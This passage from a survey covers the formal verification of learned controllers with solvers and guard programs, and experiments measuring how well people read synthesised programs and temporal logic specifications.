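The racing proofs show that the program's output stays within limits, but not that the car stays on the road, which also depends on how the car responds. Proving that requires adding the rules of the environment to the solver's conditions.

Bastani and colleagues tried both kinds of proof on the decision trees that VIPER copied from neural teachers.

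| Task | Property | Tree size | Model of the environment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | same action for all similar readings | 769 nodes | none | under 2.9 s per state |
| Toy Pong | never misses the ball | 31 nodes | exact | under 5 s |
| Pole on a cart | pole stays up for ten steps | 3 nodes | linear approximation | 1.5 s |
| Pole on a cart | returns to balance from nearby states | 3 nodes | polynomial approximation | 3.9 s |

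For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game, so they could only prove robustness, meaning that small changes in the readings leave the decision tree's action unchanged. For each leaf with a different action, a short calculation finds the smallest change in the readings that would reach it. The smallest of these changes is the safety margin. At five random states, the margins ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. A wide margin shows that the tree is consistent around that state, but its action there may still be bad.

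For a simpler version of Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle, they wrote the rules of the game into the conditions. They then used the solver Z3 to check whether a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from the new position, so the player never loses.

Z3 found a counterexample, although the tree had played perfectly in simulation. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues used this case to find a region where the tree chose a clearly poor action, and added a test at the top of the tree to correct it. Making the paddle slightly longer also removed the fault, though that changes the game instead of the controller. Z3 then proved that each repaired version never loses. The neural teacher did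 not fail on this case, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed on others.

The cart-pole proofs are limited. The safety proof covers only ten steps of a 200-step episode, and it replaces the real equations of motion with straight-line approximations. The stability proof covers unlimited time, but only for starting states within 0.03 of perfect balance on each of the four measurements. It also required a new tree, trained from a different teacher. The original tree scored perfectly but was not stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall.

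### Programs that guard a neural network

Proofs about unlimited time usually rely on an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the program controls it. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a set with a polynomial E that must satisfy three conditions:

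- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

E therefore starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state. Once a solver has found a suitable E, nobody needs to simulate the steps.

Zhu and colleagues use the proved program as a guard. A neural network normally chooses the actions. Before each action, the guard uses the model to predict the next state. If E would stay at or below zero, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the program chooses the action, and the proof guarantees that this keeps the system safe.

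In one test, a pendulum had to stay within 23 degrees of upright. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone produced 60 unsafe cases. With the program guarding it, the network produced none, and the program intervened only 65 times. In all 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, the guarded network also settled faster than the program alone. For the pole on a cart, the guarded network took 681 steps on average, while the program alone took 1,913.

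Saulières lists the guard program as a surrogate model. Reading it does not show how the network chooses its actions the rest of the time, and the safety proof covers the network only while the guard is running.

The proof also holds only for the modelled system. The model advances in steps of a hundredth of a second and replaces functions such as sines with polynomials. Zhu and colleagues can include disturbances in the proof if they know how large these can get. When they made the cart's pole 15 centimetres longer, they needed a new proof. They synthesised a new guard in 239 seconds, whereas training one of the larger networks in that experiment took at least 1,500 seconds.

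### Using failed proofs to guide the search

When a proof fails, someone has to change the controller, and the change may remove the fault that the proof exposed but create another. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) gives the example of an insulin pump whose designer responds to a failed proof by lowering the maximum dose. A computer can instead search for a controller that meets the specification from the start, although this takes more computation than checking a finished controller.

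Counterexample-guided synthesis does this by alternating between a search and a solver. In *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016), the search finds a controller that works on a small set of test inputs, and the solver looks for an input on which it fails. That input is added to the set, so the next controller must work on it too. The solver can also report that the calculation needs more numerical precision. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) searches for the controller together with a certificate, a function like E whose existence proves that the specification holds.

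Zhu and colleagues could not rely on getting a counterexample from a failed proof. Their solver may fail because the system is unsafe, or only because no polynomial of the permitted kind fits. They therefore use failures to divide the problem into cases:

1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet.
2. Search for a simple formula that imitates the network, and try to prove it safe for a region of starting states around that point.
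3. If the proof fails, halve the radius of the region and try again.
4. If it succeeds, store the formula as a new branch, with its invariant as the test for using it.
5. Stop when the branches cover every starting state.

One example is an oscillator with position x and speed y. The method first found the formula 0.39x − 1.41y, but that formula's invariant missed some starting states, including x = 2.249, y = 2. Starting from that state, the method found a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together cover every starting state. The finished program chooses between the formulas by evaluating a polynomial with eleven terms and, if necessary, another with nine.

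Evaluated by hand at the missed state, the longer polynomial is about +1,129, so its branch does not apply. The other is about −164, so the program uses the second formula and outputs about −2.70. Each test is in this program because a proof required it. The method may never finish, since the regions can keep shrinking, but it found a proved program for each of the 15 systems, with one to four branches.

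### How solving time grows

A property of a single decision need not take long to check, even in a program with many branches. Bastani and colleagues measured robustness in under three seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree, and in 36 to 40 seconds per state for a 7,967-node tree that DAgger had learned.

Repeated decisions are harder to verify because the cases multiply. A tree of 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so over 40 steps there are up to 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations. Z3 still finished the toy Pong proof in under five seconds because a solver can discard huge numbers of combinations at once, but this isn't guaranteed to work for other programs.

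Loops can make a short program hard to verify. The racing program's sum always covers five readings, so a tool can write it out as five additions. A Karel loop such as "while the front is clear, move" can run any number of times. To prove something about a corridor of any length, a tool needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass. An automatic tool has to find this invariant even when a person may see at once why the loop works.

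The invariant can have more terms when the system has more state variables. A polynomial in n variables with a maximum degree of d can have (n + d)! / (n! d!) terms. The table lists this count alongside the times Zhu and colleagues reported for three systems.

| System | Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 6 terms, no proof in 2 hours | 15 terms, 22.6 s | 45 terms, 23.6 s |
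| Self-driving car | 4 | 15 terms, no proof in 2 hours | 70 terms, 24 s | 495 terms, 25.1 s |
| Eight-car convoy | 16 | 153 terms, 172.9 s | 4,845 terms, 540.2 s | 735,471 terms, no proof in 2 hours |

A low degree may be too simple to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones, and a high degree can make the problem too hard for the solver. The convoy's program has only one branch, so a reader can't judge from its length how hard the proof is.

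### What neural network verifiers can now handle

In 2018, Verma and colleagues wrote that no verifier could handle their neural driver in a reasonable time. The network had three layers of 600 nodes, with about 720,000 weights between the layers. They noted that researchers had tested Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time, on networks at most 300 nodes wide. Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex on a neural Pong player. It took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and did not finish a fifth within an hour. Verifying their tree took under three seconds per state, although the network was trained separately and was not the tree's teacher.

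These comparisons are now out of date. Eight teams entered an annual contest for neural network verifiers in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered the next one. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems, and the best tool settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

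One set of problems uses networks of 300 nodes each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Early attempts at these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each problem. Other problems use networks about as large as the neural driver, and the largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million weights.

However, verification problems for large networks often concern small changes to a single image. The racing program's smoothness property is much broader because it covers every possible engine speed. A tool that can handle such image changes for a network of 720,000 weights may still fail to prove smoothness for a neural driver of that size.

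Two sets of problems that include both the controller and its environment are the closest match to the proofs about toy Pong and the guard programs. The first covers control tasks with two to six state variables and requires a safety proof over the whole permitted range of states. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights. The second concerns the stability of a simulated quadcopter, and its network has 275 weights. The quadcopter's motion is itself approximated by a neural network, so these proofs also depend on how accurate a model is.

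Proofs of this kind are therefore now possible for small networks, as they were for small trees in 2018. Zhu and colleagues proved programs safe for systems with 16 and 18 variables, which favours programs. But their programs calculate each action with a simple weighted sum, and they did not try the 2026 verifiers on a comparable network. The evidence for an advantage is clearer for small controllers with simple arithmetic than for programs as such.

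### Whether a proof needs a readable program

A solver needs exact rules, arithmetic it can handle and a manageable number of cases. Meaningful names, comments and sensible thresholds make no difference to it. The proof works for the pendulum program from Zhu and colleagues, even though its guard has three tests, each on a polynomial with twelve terms, and contains 45 constants in all. They call their programs interpretable, and the formulas for the actions are short, but hardly anyone could tell from the tests which branch applies without a calculator.

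A program can also be hard to prove correct even when it is easy to read. Many programmers would recognise the breadth-first search that FunSearch found for the Karel maze. But to prove automatically that it finds the shortest route in every maze, a tool would need an invariant describing which cells are in the queue and in what order.

Users also have to trust the proof tool. They can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or missing a counterexample. Second-placed Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108 problems with no listed errors. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. Users could then trust a verifier's answers without reading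 its code.

Readability matters more when a proof fails and someone has to repair the controller. In toy Pong, people worked out the repair by examining one failure and the tree's action in that region. They could then add a single test without retraining.

One set of problems in the 2026 contest concerns a neural controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers approximated the controller with linear formulas, each covering one region of inputs. The verifier must prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout each region. An engineer could then read the formulas instead of the network and know how far its output can differ from them, provided the margins are narrow and there are few enough regions to read.

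## Experiments in which people read and use synthesised programs

People need to understand a program to trace or edit a controller, though not to prove something about it, and researchers have seldom measured how well they understand it. Some early systems learned decision trees that predicted how many moves a chess endgame was from being won. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts struggled to understand these trees because they were so complex. The trees tested board features that their designers had picked carefully, so meaningful inputs were not enough to make them readable. Another early chess system limited each definition to between five and nine rules, based on an estimate of how many items short-term memory can hold.

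In the 1980s Donald Michie proposed judging a machine learning system by whether people who study what it has learned then do the task measurably better than people who study only the training examples. Ai and colleagues credit a 2018 study by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of such an improvement. People in that study classified new cases more accurately after seeing logic rules that a computer had learned from the examples.

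### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues extended this approach to a game strategy that a computer had learned as a logic program, a set of if-then rules called clauses. They define the explanatory effect of a learned program as

effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it,

measured on new positions. If people choose the right move in 60% of positions after studying examples, and in 75% after studying an explanation as well, the effect is 15 percentage points. A negative effect means that the explanation did harm. Ai and colleagues conjecture that a program helps people only if it falls inside a "cognitive window", which limits both how much they have to learn and how much work they have to do when they apply it.

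To estimate how much there is to learn, they treat a person as searching through all the programs that might explain the examples. Suppose the program has n clauses. Each clause follows one of m templates and consists of a conclusion and at most j conditions. Each of these 1 + j places holds one of p predicates, which are basic concepts such as making a legal move. The number of possible programs is then at most

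mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

With m = 4, p = 3 and j = 2, each clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 3³ = 108, so four clauses allow 108⁴, or about 136 million programs. Ai and colleagues use two predicates instead of three in their calculation for the game, so each clause multiplies the number by 32 and four clauses allow about 1.05 million programs. Adding the third predicate makes the space about 130 times as large, unless it also makes the program shorter.

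They assume that each group of people can handle a space only up to a certain size. Beyond that size, people learn only some of the clauses, and an incomplete strategy may be worse than one they would have worked out themselves.

Ai and colleagues measure a program's execution cost by adding up the symbols in every statement that arises while it runs. A noughts and crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine cells. Finding one legal move takes 34 symbols: 12 for the question (the board and a blank), 21 for the answer (the boards before and after the move) and 1 for confirming the answer. An explanation should help only if the program has a lower execution cost than a direct solution, which they define as one that uses as few basic concepts as possible. In this game, the direct solution is to try moves, consider the replies and check who wins.

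### Teaching people to win the Island Game

Ai and colleagues first used ordinary noughts and crosses, with undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found that the explanations had no consistent effect in any group. Most adults already knew the game, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm the pupils.

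They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in the original game, but few people would notice.

The learned program relies on the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. It has a rule for each distance from a win:

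- **One move:** make the move that wins.
- **Two moves:** make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **Three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair. After your opponent blocks it, you can apply the two-move rule.

Counting pairs takes less work than looking ahead. With five empty cells, a player who looks ahead may have to consider 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences of move, reply and next move, while a player who knows the two-move rule has to count the pairs on at most five boards.

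Ai and colleagues translated the logic program's clauses into English, with some manual adjustments, and showed the sentences beside highlighted boards, so nobody in the experiment read the program itself. Everyone learned what a pair is and chose moves in 15 positions, five for each distance from a win. They then practised on nine positions and found out which moves were right, but only one group saw these explanations. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the first 15 positions, without help.

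The analysis covers 58 of the 90 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose first scores were close to average. The table gives their results by distance from a win. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

| Moves to a win | Clauses | Cheaper than looking ahead? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | no | none detected |
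| Two | 2 | yes | beneficial (p = 0.028) |
| Three | 7 | yes | harmful (p = 0.005) |

This pattern fits the cognitive window. The one-move rule is short but saves no work, the two-move rule is short and saves work, and the three-move rule saves work but is long. By Ai and colleagues' measure, then, the harm came from how much people had to learn, not from the effort of executing the rule.

However, the evidence is weak. The benefit does not meet the p-value threshold of about 0.017 that a common correction for multiple tests would require with three distances. Ai and colleagues use two different comparisons to describe the harm, in one place a drop from the group's own first score and in another a worse result than the unaided group's. They repeated the experiment with 13 students at the University of Bamberg, but only nine had first scores near the average, two without explanations and seven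 with, and the effects were not significant.

Ai and colleagues also set the limit on learning after seeing the results, so the experiment did not test a limit predicted in advance. Some participants described the strategy behind moves they had made. None of the 86 descriptions of three-move wins met the standard for a good answer, and few mentioned more than two of the conditions on pairs. From these answers, the researchers inferred that the online group could learn programs of up to two clauses and the students programs of up to four, both fewer than seven. Since the templates and predicates were the same for all three rules, the limit is in effect a maximum number of clauses.

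The participants also had to remember the strategy, whereas someone tracing a controller's decision usually has the program in front of them. A seven-clause explanation that does harm when people have to recall it might still help when they can read it. The result is more relevant to people who must predict a controller's behaviour while it runs, such as an operator with no time to consult the code.

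### Teaching a part before the whole

A long program may be easier to learn in pieces. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, a method that sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. Merging two rows of fruit sorted by weight, for example, means repeatedly comparing the fruits at the front of the two rows and taking the lighter one. Participants could not see the weights and compared fruits on a simulated balance.

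Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 with near-average scores on a reasoning test. About half of these saw explanations of merging from a learned program. The program has only three clauses, but it uses no more concepts than merging requires, so it offers no shortcut. Ai and colleagues predicted that the explanations would not improve people's merging, and they found no significant effect. This agrees with the result for the one-move rule in the Island Game, although a small benefit could easily go undetected with groups of about 40.

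People who learned merging before sorting did better in the final sorting test than people who learned sorting first (p = 0.001). A possible reason is that knowing how to merge reduces the number of possible sorting programs. The sorting program has five clauses when written from basic actions, but only three if merging is available as a ready-made step. With two templates, two conditions per clause and five basic actions, the formula for the number of possible programs gives 250⁵, or about 980 billion, for five clauses. Adding merging as a sixth action and using three clauses reduces this to 432³, or about 81 million.

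A simpler explanation is that the people who learned merging first had practised sorting more recently. Everyone took the sorting test last, and the others had spent the time between their sorting practice and the test on merging. To tell the explanations apart, the experiment would have needed a group that did something unrelated before or after its sorting practice.

### Reading programs for a robot and a strategy game

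The people in these experiments learned strategies in English. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis instead asked people to read the actual programs, in what they call the first systematic evaluation of how readable programmatic policies are. Their paper, *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, is an undated preprint that Bashir has listed as under review for a 2025 conference.

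The readers were recruited through the mailing lists of two computing departments in different countries. In one department, 33 people read five Karel programs that a direct search had found for the tasks described earlier. In the other, 60 people read programs for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which workers collect resources, buildings train new units and units attack the opponent. On a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the Karel readers rated their programming experience at 2.68 on average, and the MicroRTS readers rated theirs at 1.78.

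After a tutorial and some review questions, the readers rated how interpretable each program was from 1 to 5, then chose which of several videos showed the behaviour it would produce. MicroRTS readers saw two synthesised programs and a version of each that Bashir and colleagues had padded with code that never changes the behaviour.

| Program | Lines | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
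| Karel: climb a staircase (StairClimber) | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Karel: escape a maze (Maze) | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| Karel: mark the four corners (FourCorners) | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Karel: put a marker in every cell (Seeder) | 12 | 2.53 | 66% |
| Karel: add to existing markers (TopOff) | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |
| MicroRTS program 1 | 11 | 3.90 | 56% |
| MicroRTS program 1, padded | 23 | 3.40 | 49% |
| MicroRTS program 2 | 11 | 3.90 | 59% |
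| MicroRTS program 2, padded | 23 | 3.19 | 40% |

Bashir and colleagues do not state how many videos each question offered, so the success rate from guessing is unknown. It would be 25% with four videos and 33% with three. The result for TopOff is therefore about what guessing would produce, while the result for StairClimber is clearly better. (The printed percentages fit 32 Karel readers and 63 MicroRTS readers, not 33 and 60, but this is too small a difference to matter.)

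Readers' ratings did not always match how well they answered. They gave TopOff the highest rating of the three longer Karel programs, although they understood it worst. They gave Seeder the lowest rating of all but did about as well on it as on the maze program. Some readers told Bashir and colleagues that they could easily rule out some of the Seeder videos, so a correct answer there does not prove that a reader could follow the program. Ratings can also mislead, because a reader can feel confident about a program they have misunderstood.

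### Why TopOff was hard to read

The task in TopOff is to move along the bottom row of the grid and add a marker wherever one already lies. In plain words, the synthesised program is:

```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if there is a marker here:
        while the cell on the right is clear:     move twice
        put down a marker
        while the cell on the left is blocked:    turn left, move,

turn left, move, turn right
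    move
```

The robot starts in the bottom left corner and has to face along the row, because the program moves before it ever turns. On its way along the row, it has a wall on its right and open cells on its left. The cell on the right is therefore never clear and the cell on the left is never blocked, so it skips both inner loops. These loops take up nine of the 14 lines in the original layout. For the trip along the row, the other five do all the work:

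```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if there is a marker here:
        put down a marker
    move
```

This version is as short as StairClimber, and most people who could read StairClimber could probably read it. To reduce the longer version to this one, readers have to work out which way the robot is facing and where the walls are, then notice that neither loop condition holds. Someone who assumes the loops are there for a reason will imagine the robot turning and leaving the row, and choose the wrong video.

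Seeder has a similar flaw. Its instruction to pick up a marker comes right after a loop that ends only when the robot's cell has no marker. Programs written by language models had the same problem.

The padded MicroRTS programs test the effect of useless code more directly, because padding lengthens the text from 11 lines to 23 without changing the behaviour. Average ratings fell by 0.5 for one program and 0.7 for the other, and both drops were statistically significant. The share of right answers fell by about 6 and 19 percentage points, but neither drop was significant. So padding made the programs seem harder to read and may also have made them harder to understand. The same people saw both versions in random order, so some may have recognised a program they had already worked out.

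Even without padding, only 56% and 59% of readers chose the right video for the MicroRTS programs, despite rating them at 3.90. The language has unusual rules. A loop goes through the player's units and gives each one a series of instructions. A unit skips any instruction it cannot carry out and keeps the first action it is assigned. In one example with four instructions, a worker skips the first, which trains an archer-like unit. It then collects resources if fewer than nine workers are already doing so, and otherwise attacks the nearest enemy. A base can carry out only the last instruction, which trains a worker. With six unit types and four instructions, a reader of this five-line program has 24 combinations to consider.

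Readers also need to know the state of the game, which the program text does not contain. Bashir and colleagues compare two ten-line programs that seem, on a casual reading, to prioritise training workers differently. The programs behave identically because early in the game the player has no barracks and cannot afford one, so none of the competing instructions can use up the resources.

### Using a language model as the reader

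Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Bashir and colleagues propose an automatic measure called LINT, short for LLM-based interpretability score. It rests on the assumption that someone who can describe a program's behaviour in ordinary language has understood it. Each step uses GPT-4:

1. One copy of the model receives the program and a description of its language, and explains the program's behaviour in everyday English. It may not use programming jargon or give line-by-line instructions.
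2. Another copy checks that the explanation follows these rules. If it does not, the first copy writes a new one.
3. A further copy receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and writes a program from them.
4. The score is the share of situations in which the original and the rebuilt program choose the same action, averaged over five attempts.

For the maze program, one explanation described a robot that turns right whenever it can, otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear, then moves, and stops when it finds a marker. The program rebuilt from this explanation had different code but behaved identically to the original. Other attempts went wrong, so the average across attempts was 0.63.

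Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, first tested LINT without human readers, on programs they had deliberately made obscure. They called studies with people the gold standard. The later experiment added a comparison with people and tested a simpler alternative to LINT, in which GPT-4 graded each program's readability from 0 to 1.

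| Program | LINT score | GPT-4's direct grade |
|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Maze | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| FourCorners | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Seeder | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| TopOff | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| MicroRTS program 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| MicroRTS program 1, padded | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| MicroRTS program 2 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MicroRTS program 2, padded | 0.70 | 0.75 |

LINT's correlation with readers' ratings was 0.447 for Karel and 0.278 for MicroRTS, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Its correlation with right answers, which are better evidence of understanding, was only 0.204 and 0.126. All four correlations are statistically significant, but this is weak evidence because the calculations treat each person's answer as a separate data point, although there were only five Karel programs and four MicroRTS programs. LINT's scores clearly separate the two easy Karel programs from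 the three hard ones, but the scores for the hard ones are all close to zero.

GPT-4's direct grades did not usefully predict ratings (correlations of 0.02 for Karel and −0.16 for MicroRTS) or right answers (−0.03 and −0.07). GPT-4 also graded both padded programs as more readable than the originals. LINT probably did better because an error in the explanation affects the rebuilt program, whereas the direct method doesn't check whether the grader has understood the program.

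GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may give better grades. With LINT, however, a better model could rebuild more of the programs, which would raise their scores without making them any easier for people to read. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a model's knowledge may not match a reader's. They also warn against using LINT as a target for program search, because the explanations might then carry the code in a form that only another model could use.

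Researchers continue to use language models to judge explanations. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists the technique among its keywords. The results for GPT-4 suggest that researchers need to check such grades against human readers before using them to support claims about what people understand.

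### Counting lines

Bashir and colleagues also considered simple measures of size, such as the number of lines, loops and conditions, and concluded that none reliably captures readability. Their data on human readers do not support this for line counts. Across the five Karel programs, readers gave fewer right answers as the programs got longer, apart from the tie in length between two 12-line programs. LINT ranks TopOff above both 12-line programs, although readers did far worse on it. In MicroRTS, the 11-line programs had higher ratings and more right answers than the 23-line ones.

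The case against line counts as a measure of readability comes from a set of programs in C, a general-purpose language. Three are winning entries from a contest for the most obscure program, and they have four to nine lines. Clear programs for the same tasks are longer, at 11 to 18 lines. Bashir and colleagues gave the contest entries a readability score of 0 and the clear programs a score of 1 without asking any readers.

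Few people would dispute those values, since one of the contest entries calculates π from the area of a circle drawn in dashes and underscores. But they show only that line counts fail when one program packs far more into each line than another. A synthesiser that works in a small language with one instruction per line has little room to do this, so its designers could use length as a rough guide. If they rewarded short programs, they would need to make sure the language had no dense notation that could shorten a program by packing more into each line.

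### Length or execution cost

Longer programs usually take more work to run, so the experiments seldom show whether the length or the work causes the difficulty. StairClimber and TopOff are an exception, since the work they take can be compared by counting every test and action in a run. StairClimber repeats "turn left, move, turn right, move" until it finds a marker, so a climb of ten steps takes 11 tests and 40 actions, or 51 operations. If TopOff finds a marker at each of its ten checks, it takes one move at the start, then three tests and two actions each time, which is also 51 operations.

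So the number of operations cannot explain why 75% of readers understood one program and 31% the other. But the operations are not equally hard. StairClimber only tests for a marker, while TopOff requires readers to picture the walls on both sides of the robot. The tasks and videos also differed. Despite these differences, the comparison suggests that code that never runs can be a serious burden to readers who must work out that it never runs.

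The evidence that the work of executing a program matters is more indirect. In the teaching experiments, short explanations that saved no work brought no detectable benefit. The cognitive window predicts this result, but it would also appear if the tasks were too easy to need explaining. Nobody gave readers two programs of the same length that required very different amounts of work per decision, such as a loop over three readings and a loop over thirty.

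A direct test of program length would be just as simple. One group could read the 14-line TopOff program and another the five-line version, then both could choose from the same videos. The task, vocabulary and answer options would be the same for both groups, so only the useless loops would differ. An experimenter could also ask readers to change the program, which none of these studies did.

The programs people have read in experiments so far contain hardly any arithmetic. Bashir and colleagues excluded decision trees that test weighted sums, and they expect most programmers would find such trees unreadable, though experts might be able to read small ones. The racing program, the polynomial guards, the trees rewritten from neural networks and the programs in *DiPRL* all depend on calculations of this kind.

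## Experiments in which people read temporal logic

The first arbiter specification shown earlier was only five lines long and looked reasonable, yet no program can satisfy it. A synthesiser can detect that kind of fault, but it can't tell when a specification permits something its author never wanted, because it has only the specification to work from. A person has to notice the unwanted behaviour, and someone who misreads an operator may miss it even in a short specification.

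In some systems the specification is also the readable result. They infer a temporal logic formula from recorded behaviour and present it as an explanation. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, quote one such formula from the literature, which amounts to this:

```
if z < 1.69 at all times from 470 to 491:   vy >= 3.31 at all times from 473 to 490
otherwise:                                  y < 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491
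```

The original has the form (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), with the three parts defined separately, so readers first have to recognise it as an if-then-else.

In a search of papers from 2012 to 2022, Siu and colleagues found 25 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, explainable or transparent. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

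### Always, eventually and until

The experiments with robots use signal temporal logic, or STL. It has the "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) of LTL, but its basic statements can compare measured quantities with constants, and its operators have time limits. A third operator, "until" (U), links two statements. Here is a small invented specification for a robot that has to get past some guards:

```
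G[0,30] (gap > 1)          at every step from 0 to 30, the nearest guard is more than 1 space away
and F[0,30] (at goal)      at some step from 0 to 30, the robot is at the goal
and (slow U[0,5] clear)    the path becomes clear at some step from 0 to 5,
                           and the robot is slow at every step before that
```

If the path becomes clear at step 3, the robot must be slow at steps 0, 1 and 2. From step 3 it may speed up or stay slow. If the path is still blocked after step 5, the robot has broken the specification, even if it stayed slow the whole time.

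Nesting makes formulas harder to read, because the inner time limits count from whichever step the outer operator has reached. For example, F[0,10] G[0,5] slow requires six slow steps in a row, starting no later than step 10. Swapping the operators gives a formula of the same length and depth, G[0,10] F[0,5] slow, which requires every step from 0 to 10 to be slow or to be followed by a slow step within five steps. Slow steps at 5 and 10 are enough to satisfy it.

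### Judging whether a specification guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people could use STL to check a robot's plans. They recruited 62 adults, mostly from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and emailed formal methods research groups to find experts. Participants earned $5, plus $0.67 per correct answer and a $25 bonus for the best scores.

The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. After an introduction to the rules and the notation, with practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for blue's plans, and there were three possible answers:

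- valid, because every plan that meets the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can meet it;
- invalid, because blue can meet it and still lose.

A simpler game shows why this is difficult. Suppose the robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one space of a guard, and the specification is F[0,30] (at goal) and G[0,15] (gap > 1). Many winning plans meet this specification, but so does a losing plan that comes within one space of a guard at step 20 and reaches the goal at step 25. The specification is therefore invalid, and a reader who stops after finding one winning plan will wrongly judge it valid. No one can check every plan, because a robot that can move in four directions or stay where it is has 5³⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁰, possible sequences of 30 moves.

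Participants averaged 13.6 right answers out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would score 50% on average.

Most errors came from accepting invalid specifications. Participants were right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong more often than right when blue could meet the specification and still lose. The second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found a single winning plan. In a safety check, wrongly accepting a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a dangerous specification through.

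Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for low confidence to be a useful warning of error.

### Formula, English text or decision tree

Each participant saw specifications in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English words, gave each statement its own line and indented the nested parts. The third was a decision tree with the statements as its tests, like the output of some systems that learn STL from data.

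The format did not significantly affect accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English version, and several said it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out. Some found the tree the easiest format, while others found it the hardest. As with the Karel programs, people's impressions of what they could read did not reliably predict what they understood.

This result suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. If they had been, the English version should have removed much of the difficulty. Readers of the English version still had to work out which plans the statements jointly allow, which takes most of the effort.

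### Short specifications and many errors

Siu and colleagues expected simpler specifications to be easier. They measured complexity by the number of symbols (17 to 49) and the depth of nesting (2 to 4). Neither measure significantly predicted whether an answer was right.

So a specification of a few dozen symbols is not safe to rely on just because it is short. The range of lengths might also have been wide enough to reveal a large effect of size. The longest specification was about 2.9 times as long as the shortest, and correct answers about Karel programs fell by more than half over a similar ratio. However, these specifications had no equivalent of the unused loops in TopOff.

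Size may still matter despite this result. Errors became slightly more common as both measures rose, and Siu and colleagues suspect that stronger influences, such as the bias towards approval, hid the effect. The average score was already below that of always answering "valid", which left less room for scores to fall on longer specifications. Almost any real mobile robot would need longer rules than these, and nobody can extrapolate from 49 symbols to several hundred.

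### Common misreadings

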